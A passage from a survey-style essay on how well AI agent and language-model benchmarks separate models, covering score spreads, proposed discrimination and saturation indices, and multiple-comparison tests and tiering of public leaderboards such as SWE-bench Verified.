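A leaderboard can also have more entries than models. Epoch AI explains that the DeepSWE leaderboard lists each model once for every reasoning setting, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page has results for 68 systems. Listing a model again at its lowest setting can therefore widen the score range.

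The gap between first and second place is harder to inflate in this way, and on some of these benchmarks it is large enough to matter. The 9.9-point lead on AgentCE-Bench exceeds the 6.1-point margin of error for two models tested on separate sets of tasks. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5's 14-point lead over GPT-5.4 exceeds its 12.4-point margin. GPT-5.5's 12-point lead over Opus 4.8 falls just short of a similar margin, but DeepSWE runs every task four times, and a paired comparison would probably show whether the difference is real. The second and third models on AgentCE-Bench are only one task apart. On Agents' Last Exam, the leader's advantage over each of the next 11 systems is within the margin of error by the same rough calculation.

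*PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested 10 models on 1,200 conversations with patients and found three tiers, with confidence intervals that do not overlap between tiers. It reported that triage, judging how urgently a patient needs care, separated the models most, with pass rates from 32% to 88%. The four models in the top tier all scored between 76% and 88% on triage, so less than a quarter of that 56-point range helps in choosing among them.

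### Why the same models can spread further on another test

VentureBeat compares the same models on SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, so weak models alone cannot explain DeepSWE's wider spread of scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. Datacurve attributes the difference to problems with SWE-Bench Pro, saying that models may have memorised its solutions and that its grading is unreliable.

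Task length is another likely cause of the wider spread. A reference solution adds 668 lines of code on average in DeepSWE and 120 in SWE-Bench Pro. As with the ten tool calls in the formatting example, more steps magnify a small difference. If one programmer gets each piece of a job right 95% of the time and another 90%, their success rates differ by 5 points on a one-piece job and 18 points on a five-piece job. Both gaps are real, and the larger one matters more to a company that gives agents large jobs. But because the gap depends on how long the designers made the tasks, the wider spread alone does not show that DeepSWE measures programming ability better. Designers can also widen a spread by choosing tasks on which models happen to differ.

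Ge also claims that the DeepSWE scores reflect what developers experience in their daily work. Testing this would mean comparing the scores with developers' own judgements of the models, and VentureBeat does not report such a comparison.

Much of the score spread in OfficeEval appears to come from crashed programs rather than differences in office skills. In the single-call test in *Mind the Gap*, many of the models' programs crashed, and the seven models rank in the same order by score as by the share of their programs that ran. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3%, but Claude's programs ran 61.5% of the time and Gemini's only 29.4%. If crashed programs scored zero, the two models averaged about 60 and 55 points per working program. These averages are approximate, because an unedited document can score a few points and the tasks on which Gemini's programs ran may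 have been easier. Still, they suggest that most of the 20-point gap came from crashes.

When Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked as agents and could repair their programs, 98% to 99% of the programs ran, and scores rose to 53.0% for Opus 4.7 and 68.8% for GPT-5.5. The crashes that had separated the models nearly disappeared, yet these two models, which had tied before, were now about 16 points apart. Each used its own company's scaffold, so the new gap is between combinations of model and scaffold.

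### Suites where almost every system fails

The hardest level of Agents' Last Exam has 38 tasks. Of the 29 systems, 25 passed none and four passed one. Sun and colleagues say that these tasks "anchor the benchmark's long-term headroom", meaning that they leave future systems plenty of room to improve. They do, but pass rates at this level are useless for ranking today's systems. The overall leader, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, is among the 25 with no passes. A system that passes none of 38 tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 7.6%, at 95% confidence.

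Near-zero scores also need a check that systems are failing for the right reasons. In one task, an agent had to transcribe an orchestral recording and deliver a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. It exported the music file, but the grader could not confirm the other two and gave it zero without assessing the transcription. Strict conditions like this stop agents from earning credit for superficial work, but they also mean that a zero may reflect a missing file rather than a poor transcription.

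The failed runs provide better evidence. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold across the public tasks, and about three quarters involved misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote improvised scripts instead of using the professional software. Low scores seem to reflect difficulty with the work, at least for this one system.

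Partial credit restores some spread on the hardest level, where average scores run from 0 to 12.8%, but these scores don't follow the overall order very closely. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0% of all tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 13.2%, yet on the hardest level Opus 4.7 earned 10.0% partial credit and Fable 5 earned 5.2%.

SpatialBench-Long has only 24 tasks, and each system attempted each task three times. Three systems tied for first place with 8 passes out of 72, and the last had 1. SpatialBench-Long claims in a heading that its grading "stratifies frontier models", but acknowledges below it that the leaders are not cleanly separated. Across all 15 systems, 6.6% of runs passed. If all runs were independent, the scores of 15 identical systems with that pass rate would span about 10 percentage points by chance, and the actual scores span 9.7. Repeated runs on the same task tend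 to agree, so the true chance range is somewhat narrower. Even so, the scores give little reason to believe in any particular order.

ProgramBench, another suite in the DeepLearning.AI article, requires agents to rebuild 200 existing programs. No model has produced a program that passes every test. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. No other model reached that threshold on any program. The order looks sensible, but Opus 4.7 leads Opus 4.6 by only one program. The designers also used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose the programs and generate the tests, which may have favoured Claude models.

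Scores near the maximum also make agents hard to separate. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) ran three agents on 41 kinds of electrical engineering task, and the strongest came so close to full marks that the paper does not present a sharp ranking. Most of the separation it found came from a weaker agent failing a task that the others solved. All three agents failed one energy storage task in the same way. That task does not separate them, but it reveals a shared weakness, and the designers checked that the task itself was not at fault.

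### Checking the order against what was known

AgentCE-Bench does well on the known-order test. Qwen3.5 models come in two designs, and the benchmark ranks the five models of one design and the three of the other in order of size. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of putting both groups in order.

The three MiniMax models that Yang and colleagues tested are successive versions of one model, each with 229 billion parameters. Their scores rise from 44.1% to 57.1% and then 58.6%, and the last increase is only five tasks out of 324. Yang and colleagues claim this as a third series in which scores rise with size, but it shows newer versions scoring higher.

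The paper has stronger evidence than the order or range of the scores. Yang and colleagues kept 15 gaps in each plan and added more decoys, which are choices that fit their own slot but break a rule for the whole plan. Scores fell steadily for all three models tested. This shows that scores respond to the difficulty the designers meant to create, which is close to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for. It supports reading the score as a measure of planning under constraints. It is less clear whether the score also measures how well a model would work as an agent in general, since every task is a variant of the same puzzle.

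DeepSWE's ranking also matches what people would have expected from the models' sizes and release dates. GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 56% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 24%. In the Claude family, Opus 4.7 scored 54%, Sonnet 4.6 32% and Haiku 4.5 0%. A random ranking would put both families in the expected order one time in 36, on average.

Agents' Last Exam also puts GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4, but the lead is 16.8 points in the Codex scaffold and only 0.6 points, or about one task, in the OpenClaw scaffold. Ranking two models correctly is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark measures the gap between them accurately.

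AgentBench reports a near tie between two sizes of Llama 2, with 0.78 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 13-billion one. Liu and colleagues were surprised, reran the experiment and got the same scores. They suggest that the larger model had too little training for its size, since both had trained on the same amount of text. That may be right, but the tie comes from one environment, the online shop, where the 70-billion model scored 5.6, the 13-billion model 25.3 and even the 7-billion model 11.6. Without the shop, the 70-billion model leads by about 0.86 to 0.76. A general lack of training would not obviously make a model so much worse at shopping in particular, so a mismatch with that environment's format seems at least as likely.

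### Three research agents and 70 consulting problems

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested three agents that search for information and write reports: OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Gemini 3.1 Pro deep-research and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. Each responded to 70 management consulting prompts, many with deliberate traps such as inconsistent units. Former consultants graded the responses, and the paper describes the results as support for "a discriminating evaluation framework for frontier deep research agents".

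Under pass/fail grading, the agents are practically equal. To pass, a response had to satisfy at least 80% of about 15 specific checks, average at least 2.5 out of 3 on five criteria, and avoid a zero on any of those criteria. Of the 70 prompts, o3 passed 11, and Claude and Gemini passed 9 each. All three failed the same 45 prompts, so those prompts don't separate the agents under pass/fail grading.

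The designers also give each response a continuous score from 0 to 100, half from the checks and half from the criteria. By this measure, Gemini had the best response on 37.6% of prompts, o3 on 35.5% and Claude on 26.9%, with ties shared. Three equally good agents would produce wins at least this uneven about half the time (chi-squared test against an even split, p ≈ 0.5), although the designers call the result "meaningful capability differentiation".

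Asthana and colleagues report average continuous scores of 61.4 for o3, 52.6 for Gemini and 38.5 for Claude. They compared each pair with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size and direction of the difference on each prompt, and corrected for multiple comparisons. Only the difference between o3 and Claude was significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.001. McNemar's test on the pass/fail results showed no significant difference between any pair. Gemini had the most wins, but o3 had the highest average score.

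About half of o3's lead over Claude comes from a scoring rule. The continuous score drops to zero if a response gets a zero on any of the five criteria, which happened to 29 of Claude's responses and 7 of o3's. Without that rule, the gap shrinks from 22.9 points to 11.3. Several passages in the paper rank Claude first and o3 last, the reverse of its tables. They seem to be left over from an earlier, smaller round, since one refers to 42 attempts per agent instead of 70.

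Some of the remaining gap may come from access to files. A model that sorted the graders' comments flagged 27 prompts on which Claude had apparently not read the files supplied with the task, compared with 3 for o3, down from 20 in an earlier version of the experiment. Asthana and colleagues attribute o3's improvement to variation between runs, but the agent's connection to its files could also have improved. An agent that never opens a file it needs will write a bad report however well it reasons, and the cause could be either the model or the software that was supposed to deliver the file.

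## Surveys of many benchmarks: indices that put a number on discrimination

Benchmark designers support the claim that their benchmark separates models with whatever evidence their results provide, such as a wide range of scores, a clear leader or a set of tiers. Several research groups have instead proposed formulas that turn a table of scores into a single number, so that people can compare benchmarks. The formulas measure different properties, so the same table can do well on one and badly on another.

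### Pairs of models with separate intervals

An early formula comes from a test of chatbots. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard-Auto from 500 demanding prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. Li and colleagues then drew new sets of judgments at random from the ones they had, 100 times over, and recalculated the scores each time. The middle 95% of a model's recalculated scores is its confidence interval, and

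separability = pairs of models whose intervals do not overlap ÷ all pairs

Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the 190 possible pairs among 20 models, while MT-Bench, an older test with 160 prompts, separated 22.6%. MT-Bench's ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from human votes, so a benchmark can get the broad order right while leaving most individual comparisons uncertain.

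In the invented table of four models, only D's interval overlaps none of the others, so separability is 3 of 6 pairs. This rule is stricter than testing the differences directly, which separates five pairs, all except A and B.

Separating two models is different from putting them in the right order, and Li and colleagues measure the second with an agreement score. A pair counts +1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate the two models in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, separability was 87.4% and agreement 90.9%. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, separability was still 81.6%, but agreement fell to 65.6%. (Agreement could not exceed separability if the average covered all pairs, so it probably covers only those that the human votes separate.)

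Some of the score differences came from style. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8.

### Spread relative to the average score

*Benchmark²*, the survey of 15 question-answering benchmarks and 11 models that also checked rankings against model size, uses a Discriminability Score:

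DS = (standard deviation of scores ÷ mean score) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

Qian and colleagues do not say which standard deviation they use, but their published values match the population version, which divides by the number of models. For the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, that version gives their figure of 0.74, while the sample version, which divides by one less than the number of models, gives 0.77. The four invented models have a mean score of 46 and a population standard deviation of 16.1 (the 19 points quoted earlier is the sample version). Five of the six pairs differ by more than 2 points, so DS is 0.35 × 0.91, or 0.32.

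Dividing by the mean gives a harder benchmark a higher DS for the same spread of scores. If the invented benchmark reported failures instead of successes, the mean would be 54 and DS would fall to 0.27, even though the gaps between the models would be the same.

Applying the formula to failure rates instead of success rates can reverse the order of real benchmarks. The last column of this table shows the formula's results for failure rates calculated from Qian and colleagues' scores.

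| Benchmark | Range of scores | Mean | Standard deviation | DS from successes | DS from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0–53% | 19.4% | 14.8 points | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| MATH-500 | 49–87% | 71.5% | 11.9 points | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| ARC | 56–95% | 86.8% | 10.8 points | 0.11 | 0.73 |

Qian and colleagues regard a DS above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as minimal. By that standard AIME is excellent and MATH-500, another mathematics test, is poor. But the formula ignores the number of questions, which is 30 for AIME and 500 for MATH-500. If each model's score is given a 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which works even for scores of zero), the intervals are separate for 36 of the 55 pairs of models on MATH-500 and 13 of the 55 on AIME, even though MATH-500 has a much lower DS.

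The same problem affects their conclusion that benchmarks rarely combine high discriminability with high agreement with model size. ARC, one of their main examples, has the best alignment score of the 15 benchmarks and the lowest DS. If discriminability were measured by failures, ARC would be high on both.

DS is also imprecise with so few models. Qian and colleagues' 95% interval for AIME runs from 0.54 to 1.19, and the one for ARC runs from 0.06 to 0.51, or from minimal to good.

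They also used their measures to shorten the benchmarks to about 35% of their questions. They favoured questions that spread the models out, and dropped many on which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family. The range of the 11 models' average scores grew from 41 points to 77, but the ranking barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93 between the full and shortened versions. A designer can therefore nearly double the spread by selecting questions and still learn almost nothing new about which models are better.

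### The two measures in the Benchmark Health Index

The largest survey is by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*. They collected scores on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Their discrimination score combines two measures. The Effective Differentiation Ratio (EDR) counts pairs of models:

EDR = pairs more than δ apart ÷ all pairs, where δ is 2% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores

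The Robust Coefficient of Variation (RCV) measures how widely the middle 80% of scores are spread:

RCV = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) ÷ 100

Despite its name, RCV does not divide by the mean, so its value is the same whether it is computed from success rates or failure rates. For the invented models, with the usual interpolation between scores, RCV is (59.7 − 27.5) ÷ 100, or 0.32.

EDR is 6 of 6. The scores span 40 points, so δ is 0.8 points, and even A's one-point lead over B counts as a difference. δ shrinks with the range of scores, whatever the number of tasks, so it isn't tied to the noise that Zhu, Wang and colleagues say it filters. Suppose again that ten companies submit the same coin-tossing system to a 100-task benchmark. Their scores would span about 15 points by chance, so δ would be about 0.3 points, and every pair without an exact tie would count as different. EDR would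 average about 94%, which is higher than the 91% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that ranks first in the whole index.

The next table shows how the indices respond to changes in the invented results.

| Invented results | Separate intervals | DS | EDR | RCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 3 of 6 | 0.32 | 6 of 6 | 0.32 |
| Failures instead of successes | 3 of 6 | 0.27 | 6 of 6 | 0.32 |
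| Without D | 0 of 3 | 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 0.12 |
| With a fifth model that solves 2 tasks | 7 of 10 | 0.58 | 9 of 10 | 0.50 |
| Same percentages on 10,000 tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.32 | 6 of 6 | 0.32 |

Increasing the benchmark to 10,000 tasks is the only change in the table that makes the scores more precise, and only the count of separate intervals improves as a result. Adding or removing a weak model moves DS between minimal and good, although the comparison between A, B and C stays the same. The fifth model also changes whether A and B count as different under EDR, because it widens the range and raises δ to 1.16 points.

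### What the Health Index finds

Zhu, Wang and colleagues rescale EDR and RCV and combine them, with roughly equal weight, into a discrimination score from 0 to 1. A second score measures headroom, mostly as one minus the average score, with stronger models counting for more. A third measures how many models, especially strong ones, have reported results on the benchmark. The overall index weights the three scores about equally.

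Here are their results for six agent benchmarks and HumanEval, the set of 164 programming questions.

| Benchmark | Models | RCV | EDR | Discrimination | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | 3 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench Telecom (phone company support) | 25 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 36 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
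| SWE-bench (software issues) | 57 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 27 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| HumanEval | 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (longer software issues) | 14 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

τ²-bench Telecom has one of the best discrimination scores in the survey and very little headroom. These two facts fit together if most of the spread comes from weak models. The middle 80% of scores covers 64 points, but the average score, weighted towards stronger models, is 89%. Of the 300 pairs of models, 66 are within δ of each other, which is as many as twelve tied models would produce. Zhu, Wang and colleagues call the benchmark's logic "highly precise for ranking". That may be true of the whole field of 25 models, but a buyer choosing among the strongest would probably get little help from it.

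HumanEval has a perfect EDR based on four models, because all six gaps between their scores exceed the threshold δ. Its RCV implies a range of at most 18 points, so δ is less than 0.4 points. A single question is worth 0.6 points, so any two models whose scores differ by one question count as effectively different. Wang estimated that the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval, with one run and no pairing, was 11 points. Despite the perfect result on their own ratio, Zhu, Wang and colleagues list HumanEval among the benchmarks known to be saturated, and write that its performance gaps have narrowed "below the threshold of effective discrimination".

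SWE-Lancer ranks second in the index based on results from three models. With three models, EDR can only be two thirds or 1 unless all of them tie, because the middle score can be within 2% of the score range from only one of the other two. Zhu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that EDR takes few values when there are few models, but they still accept any benchmark with at least three models.

SWE-Bench Pro has the opposite problem, since its low discrimination score comes from 14 models whose middle 80% spans only 7 points. VentureBeat's comparison, which included the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a 30-point range on the same benchmark. Companies probably report SWE-Bench Pro mainly for their strongest models, which makes it look less discriminating than a benchmark they also report for weaker models.

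The ranking of benchmarks is fairly stable, which is evidence that the index is reliable but not that it is valid. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues varied δ from 0.5% to 5% of the range, the new rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.958 with the original. An update in June 2026 added 16 models and 27 benchmarks. The rankings of the benchmarks included both before and after the update had a correlation of 0.985, and seven of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

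### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether benchmarks still separate the best models. They studied 60 text benchmarks, which include some recent agent benchmarks and were chosen mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically alike and score close to its ceiling, and stagnated when the top models are alike but score far from the ceiling. (In earlier sections, "saturated" covers both.) Stagnation might end when a better kind of model arrives. Saturation can be good news, since on a valid test it means that models have mastered the task.

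Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a benchmark of n tasks:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 where it was very high. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the same index to tests of creative writing.

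The formula divides by √n where the standard error would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but the formula therefore treats a benchmark with 500 tasks as if it had about 22. Suppose the best model scores 80% on 500 tasks and the fifth scores 73%. The index is 0.74, which counts as high saturation. The ordinary margin of error for the difference is 5.2 points, however, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 7-point gap. The count of 29 probably includes some benchmarks that can still separate their first and fifth models.

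When Akhtar and colleagues used n itself, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, but their ranking changed much less (Spearman 0.92). The paper's comparison of older and newer benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the share of benchmarks it calls saturated.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, which is how close the top models are to the benchmark's ceiling. The true ceiling of most benchmarks is unknown, so the formula uses the best score so far, and the top model is always at the ceiling. Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks on which the leading system passed 24%, would get 0.96, or very high saturation. Its designers call it far from saturated. Both descriptions are fair, because the leaders' scores are close together and they still fail most of the tasks. OfficeEval's single-call results would get 0.004 because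 the fifth model is far behind, even though the top two are only 0.4 points apart.

### Age, hidden tests and expert authors

Akhtar and colleagues also examined which benchmark features are associated with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it as only suggestive. In a regression that included all the features, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent effects.

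The effect of size is partly built into the index. If two benchmarks produce the same scores, the one with more tasks has a smaller error term, a larger R and a lower saturation index. The regression therefore does not provide independent evidence that large benchmarks spread models further apart. The advice to write more tasks is still sound, because more tasks make real differences easier to detect.

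The paper claims that hiding the test questions does not prevent saturation. Designers often keep questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but they had 56 public ones and only four private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The result is therefore compatible with hidden tests helping a great deal or not at all. Another version of the paper counts 52 public and eight private benchmarks, so the classification was also uncertain.

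Expert curation looks more promising, since benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Several, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. The abstract says that resistance to saturation "is impacted by expert-curation, not by public test data", but the body of the paper adds the caveat that the kinds of curation differ in age, which could explain part of the pattern. Experts may also write harder questions, which would delay saturation even if the questions didn't measure the intended ability.

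### Published scores and no outside measure of ability

Li and colleagues could compare their rankings with human votes, and Qian and colleagues could compare theirs with model size. The two larger surveys have no such check. The Health Index estimates each model's ability, but only from that model's wins on the other benchmarks, and it uses the estimate only for headroom and adoption. If many benchmarks share a fault, a model that benefits from it will look more able than it is.

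Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested their index by comparing seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated with five that still appear in reports on leading models. The saturated benchmarks averaged 0.225 and the others averaged 0.605. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adoption score also measures appearance in model reports. The researchers describe the result as "face validity rather than criterion validity", meaning that the index looks sensible but nobody has compared it with an independent measure of benchmark quality.

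Published scores also come from different test conditions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues note that model reports do not always disclose the prompts, settings or test version. For agent benchmarks, the scaffold can differ too. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 16 points higher on OfficeEval when it ran in Claude Code instead of answering in a single call. A survey that collected one company's single-call score and another's agent score would count the scaffold's effect as discrimination between models.

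A faulty benchmark can also score well on these indices. The Health Index gives the airline part of τ-bench 0.59 for discrimination and 0.48 for headroom, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues take the headroom as a sign of "robust resistance to templated learning". Yet an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the same test. Someone had to run the empty agent and check which tasks it passed, because neither the spread of scores nor their average could have revealed the fault.

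The same point holds for every index in the formatting example from the theory section, where five equally good programming models differ only in how reliably they format tool calls. On 1,000 tasks, all ten pairs of models have separate intervals, and EDR is 10 of 10. DS is 0.32, the same as for the four invented models. RCV is 0.50, which would give the benchmark a discrimination score of about 0.88 in the Health Index, higher than BrowseComp's. The saturation index is practically zero.

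## Re-analyses of public leaderboards: which differences exceed chance

The indices in the previous section describe whole benchmarks, but someone choosing a system usually wants to compare particular pairs, such as the first and fifth entries on a leaderboard. Testing whether one is really better than the other requires the results for each task, which a few leaderboards publish. In 2026, several groups used those results to estimate how much of the published order could be due to chance.

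### From one pair to forty-five

A paired test such as McNemar's is enough to compare a single pair of systems. By convention, the two count as separated if the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided, is below 0.05.

But a top ten contains 45 pairs, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If all ten systems were equally good, about two pairs on average would appear to differ by chance, and the probability of at least one such false difference would be about 63%. A reader who looks for the biggest gap in the table is likely to pick a false difference. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about confidence intervals for ranks. A 95% interval for one model's rank assumes the model was named in advance, so it may not hold 95% of the time for a model picked because it came first.

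Holm's procedure corrects for this by requiring smaller p-values. It sorts the pairs from smallest p-value to largest. With 45 pairs, the first p-value must be below 0.05/45, the second below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. The procedure keeps the chance of even one false separation at or below 5%.

The correction can change a result substantially. In the invented table of four models, the unpaired test separated A and B from C, with p-values of about 0.03 and 0.045. The three pairs that include D have far smaller p-values, so they are tested first and pass. The threshold for the next pair is then 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the p-values for A against C and B against C are both above it. The three tiers therefore become two, with A, B and C in one and D in the other.

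Correcting for multiple comparisons also leaves fewer models separated on real benchmarks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on the same 280 chains of coding tasks. McNemar's test found significant differences in 26 of the 45 pairs of models, but only 17 remained significant after Holm's correction, and the leader's advantage over the runner-up was among those that did not.

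Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs of the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified. They found significant differences in 194 pairs before correcting for multiple comparisons and in 41 after. If all thirty entries were equally good, about 22 pairs would differ significantly by chance before correction, so most of the 194 differences are probably real. But no entry differs significantly from the one ranked directly below it, with or without correction. These neighbours are typically one task apart, and the smallest p-value among the 29 pairs is 0.545.

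### How the tier procedure works

Dong and colleagues used a four-step procedure that aimed to produce trustworthy tiers even though each tier's leader is, by definition, the system that happened to score highest.

1. For every pair of agents, they take the difference in results on each task, average it over the tasks, and divide by its standard error. The result is a paired t-statistic, which is large when one agent is consistently ahead.

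2. They work out how large these statistics get by luck. Within each task, they shuffle which agent gets which result. A task that six of the ten agents solved still has six successes, but they now belong to random agents. After shuffling every task, they recompute the statistic for all pairs and keep only the largest. Many repetitions show how big the largest gap tends to be when the agents are interchangeable.

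3. A pair separates if its real statistic exceeds 95% of those largest shuffled values. They then set the separated pairs aside and repeat the comparison for the rest, which face a slightly lower bar because fewer pairs remain. Statisticians call this a step-down max-T test.

4. They walk down the ranking as described earlier, starting a new tier whenever an agent separates from the current tier's leader.

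*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a report on a language-processing competition, had already used the walk in the last step to group tied systems. Dong and colleagues add the correction in the second and third steps. In simulations with ten equally good agents, their procedure wrongly split the group 3% to 6% of the time. Applying Holm's procedure only to the comparisons made during the walk wrongly split it 11% to 24% of the time, because that approach does not account for the other agents that might have come first.

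### Three top tens

In September 2024, the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Since March 2025, the top ten have formed one or two tiers. In September 2026, they spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier, and none of the 45 pairs among them differed significantly.

The ten systems fall into a single tier, but they came fairly close to splitting into two. When Dong and colleagues redrew the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, 59% of the redraws gave two tiers. Redrawing adds chance variation to scores that already contain some, so it tends to exaggerate differences, but a modest real gap between the top and bottom of the ten would not be surprising. Liu and colleagues note that the public entries date from 2023 to 2025, so the result does not show that the newest models are equally hard to tell apart.

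On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, the top ten also form one tier, with no statistically distinguishable difference in any of the 45 pairs. OSWorld-Verified tests whether agents can operate a computer's graphical interface. Dong and colleagues could test only seven of its top ten, because the other three had no task-by-task records. Those seven form two tiers, with two leading agents ahead of a tied group.

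On OSWorld-Verified, however, no two agents adjacent in the ranking differ significantly, even across the boundary between the tiers. The third agent is significantly worse than the first but not the second. A tier boundary can therefore fall between two agents that the benchmark cannot tell apart, and a customer who treats it as the line between good and mediocre agents will be misled.

The number of systems in the first tier also depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues put 8 of the top 30 SWE-bench Verified systems in that tier without a correction, and 19 with Holm's procedure. Dong and colleagues, using their own test, put 23 there.

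Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, give each model a range of possible ranks instead of drawing boundaries. The range depends on how many models are significantly better than it and how many are significantly worse. In a field of ten, a model with two significantly better and five significantly worse could rank anywhere from third to fifth. If no two models differ significantly, every model's range is first to tenth.

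They also tested a popular shortcut, which redraws the test data many times and records the range of ranks each model gets. In simulations with tied models, these ranges contained the true ranks about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges built from pairwise tests. Each redraw puts tied models in some order, so the shortcut can make a tie look like a ranking.

### Why this is not simply a ceiling

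The top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified score close together even though all of them leave many solvable tasks unsolved. The best entry solves 79.2% of the tasks, while 91% were solved by at least one of the ten. A system that solved all of that 91% would lead by about 12 points, a difference the test would easily detect.

The 91% shows that scores higher than the leaders' are possible. It does not mean that the existing systems could be combined into a much better one, because ten systems have ten chances at each task, and some of the successes will be lucky or will be incorrect solutions that weak tests accepted.

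The test is also strong enough to find ordinary differences. It has 80% power to detect a true gap of about 6.3 points. When Dong and colleagues applied it to ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart, each entry fell in its own tier. The largest gap between neighbours in the current top ten is 1.4 points.

SWE-bench's much larger Test split has 2,294 tasks, and the 24 systems that Liu and colleagues examined on it score from 0.2% to 52.6%. The difference exceeds chance for 14 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring systems. The typical gap between neighbours is 42 tasks, or 1.8 percentage points, instead of one task. More tasks and more varied systems both help to separate neighbours, but this comparison does not show how much each contributes.

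### A second method on the same top ten

Huang used records from June 2026 to compare the 45 pairs in the SWE-bench Verified top ten and gave each pair one of three labels. A pair is "underpowered" if the 95% interval around the score gap includes zero or the gap is smaller than 2 points. It is "target-sensitive" if the interval is precise enough but the conclusion changes materially when every software repository counts equally. It is "stable" if the lead holds under all of these checks.

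With a separate interval for each pair, 5 pairs are stable, 1 is target-sensitive and 39 are underpowered. Huang then widens the intervals to give a 95% chance that all 45 contain their true gaps. Every widened interval includes zero, so none of the five leads is still stable.

Five stable pairs may seem to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found no separations at all. The two analyses differ in three respects:

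| | Dong and colleagues | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Score compared | Every task counts equally | Every repository counts equally |
| Smallest gap that counts | Any gap above chance | 2 points |
| Allowance for 45 comparisons | Always | Only in the second analysis |

Correcting for the number of comparisons probably explains most of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, used ordinary scores that count every task equally. Without the correction, however, Liu and colleagues' first tier ends after the eighth entry, so the ninth, at 75.6%, is significantly worse than the leader. With either kind of score, a few differences are significant without the correction and none are with it.

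Huang notes that a separate interval is suitable for a pair named in advance, so a company that has already narrowed its choice to two systems can look at that pair alone. If it instead reads down the table to find the best system, it is in effect comparing them all and needs the correction for multiple comparisons.

### How many tasks a gap requires

The same reasoning tells a designer how large to make a benchmark. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired tests. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, it comes to

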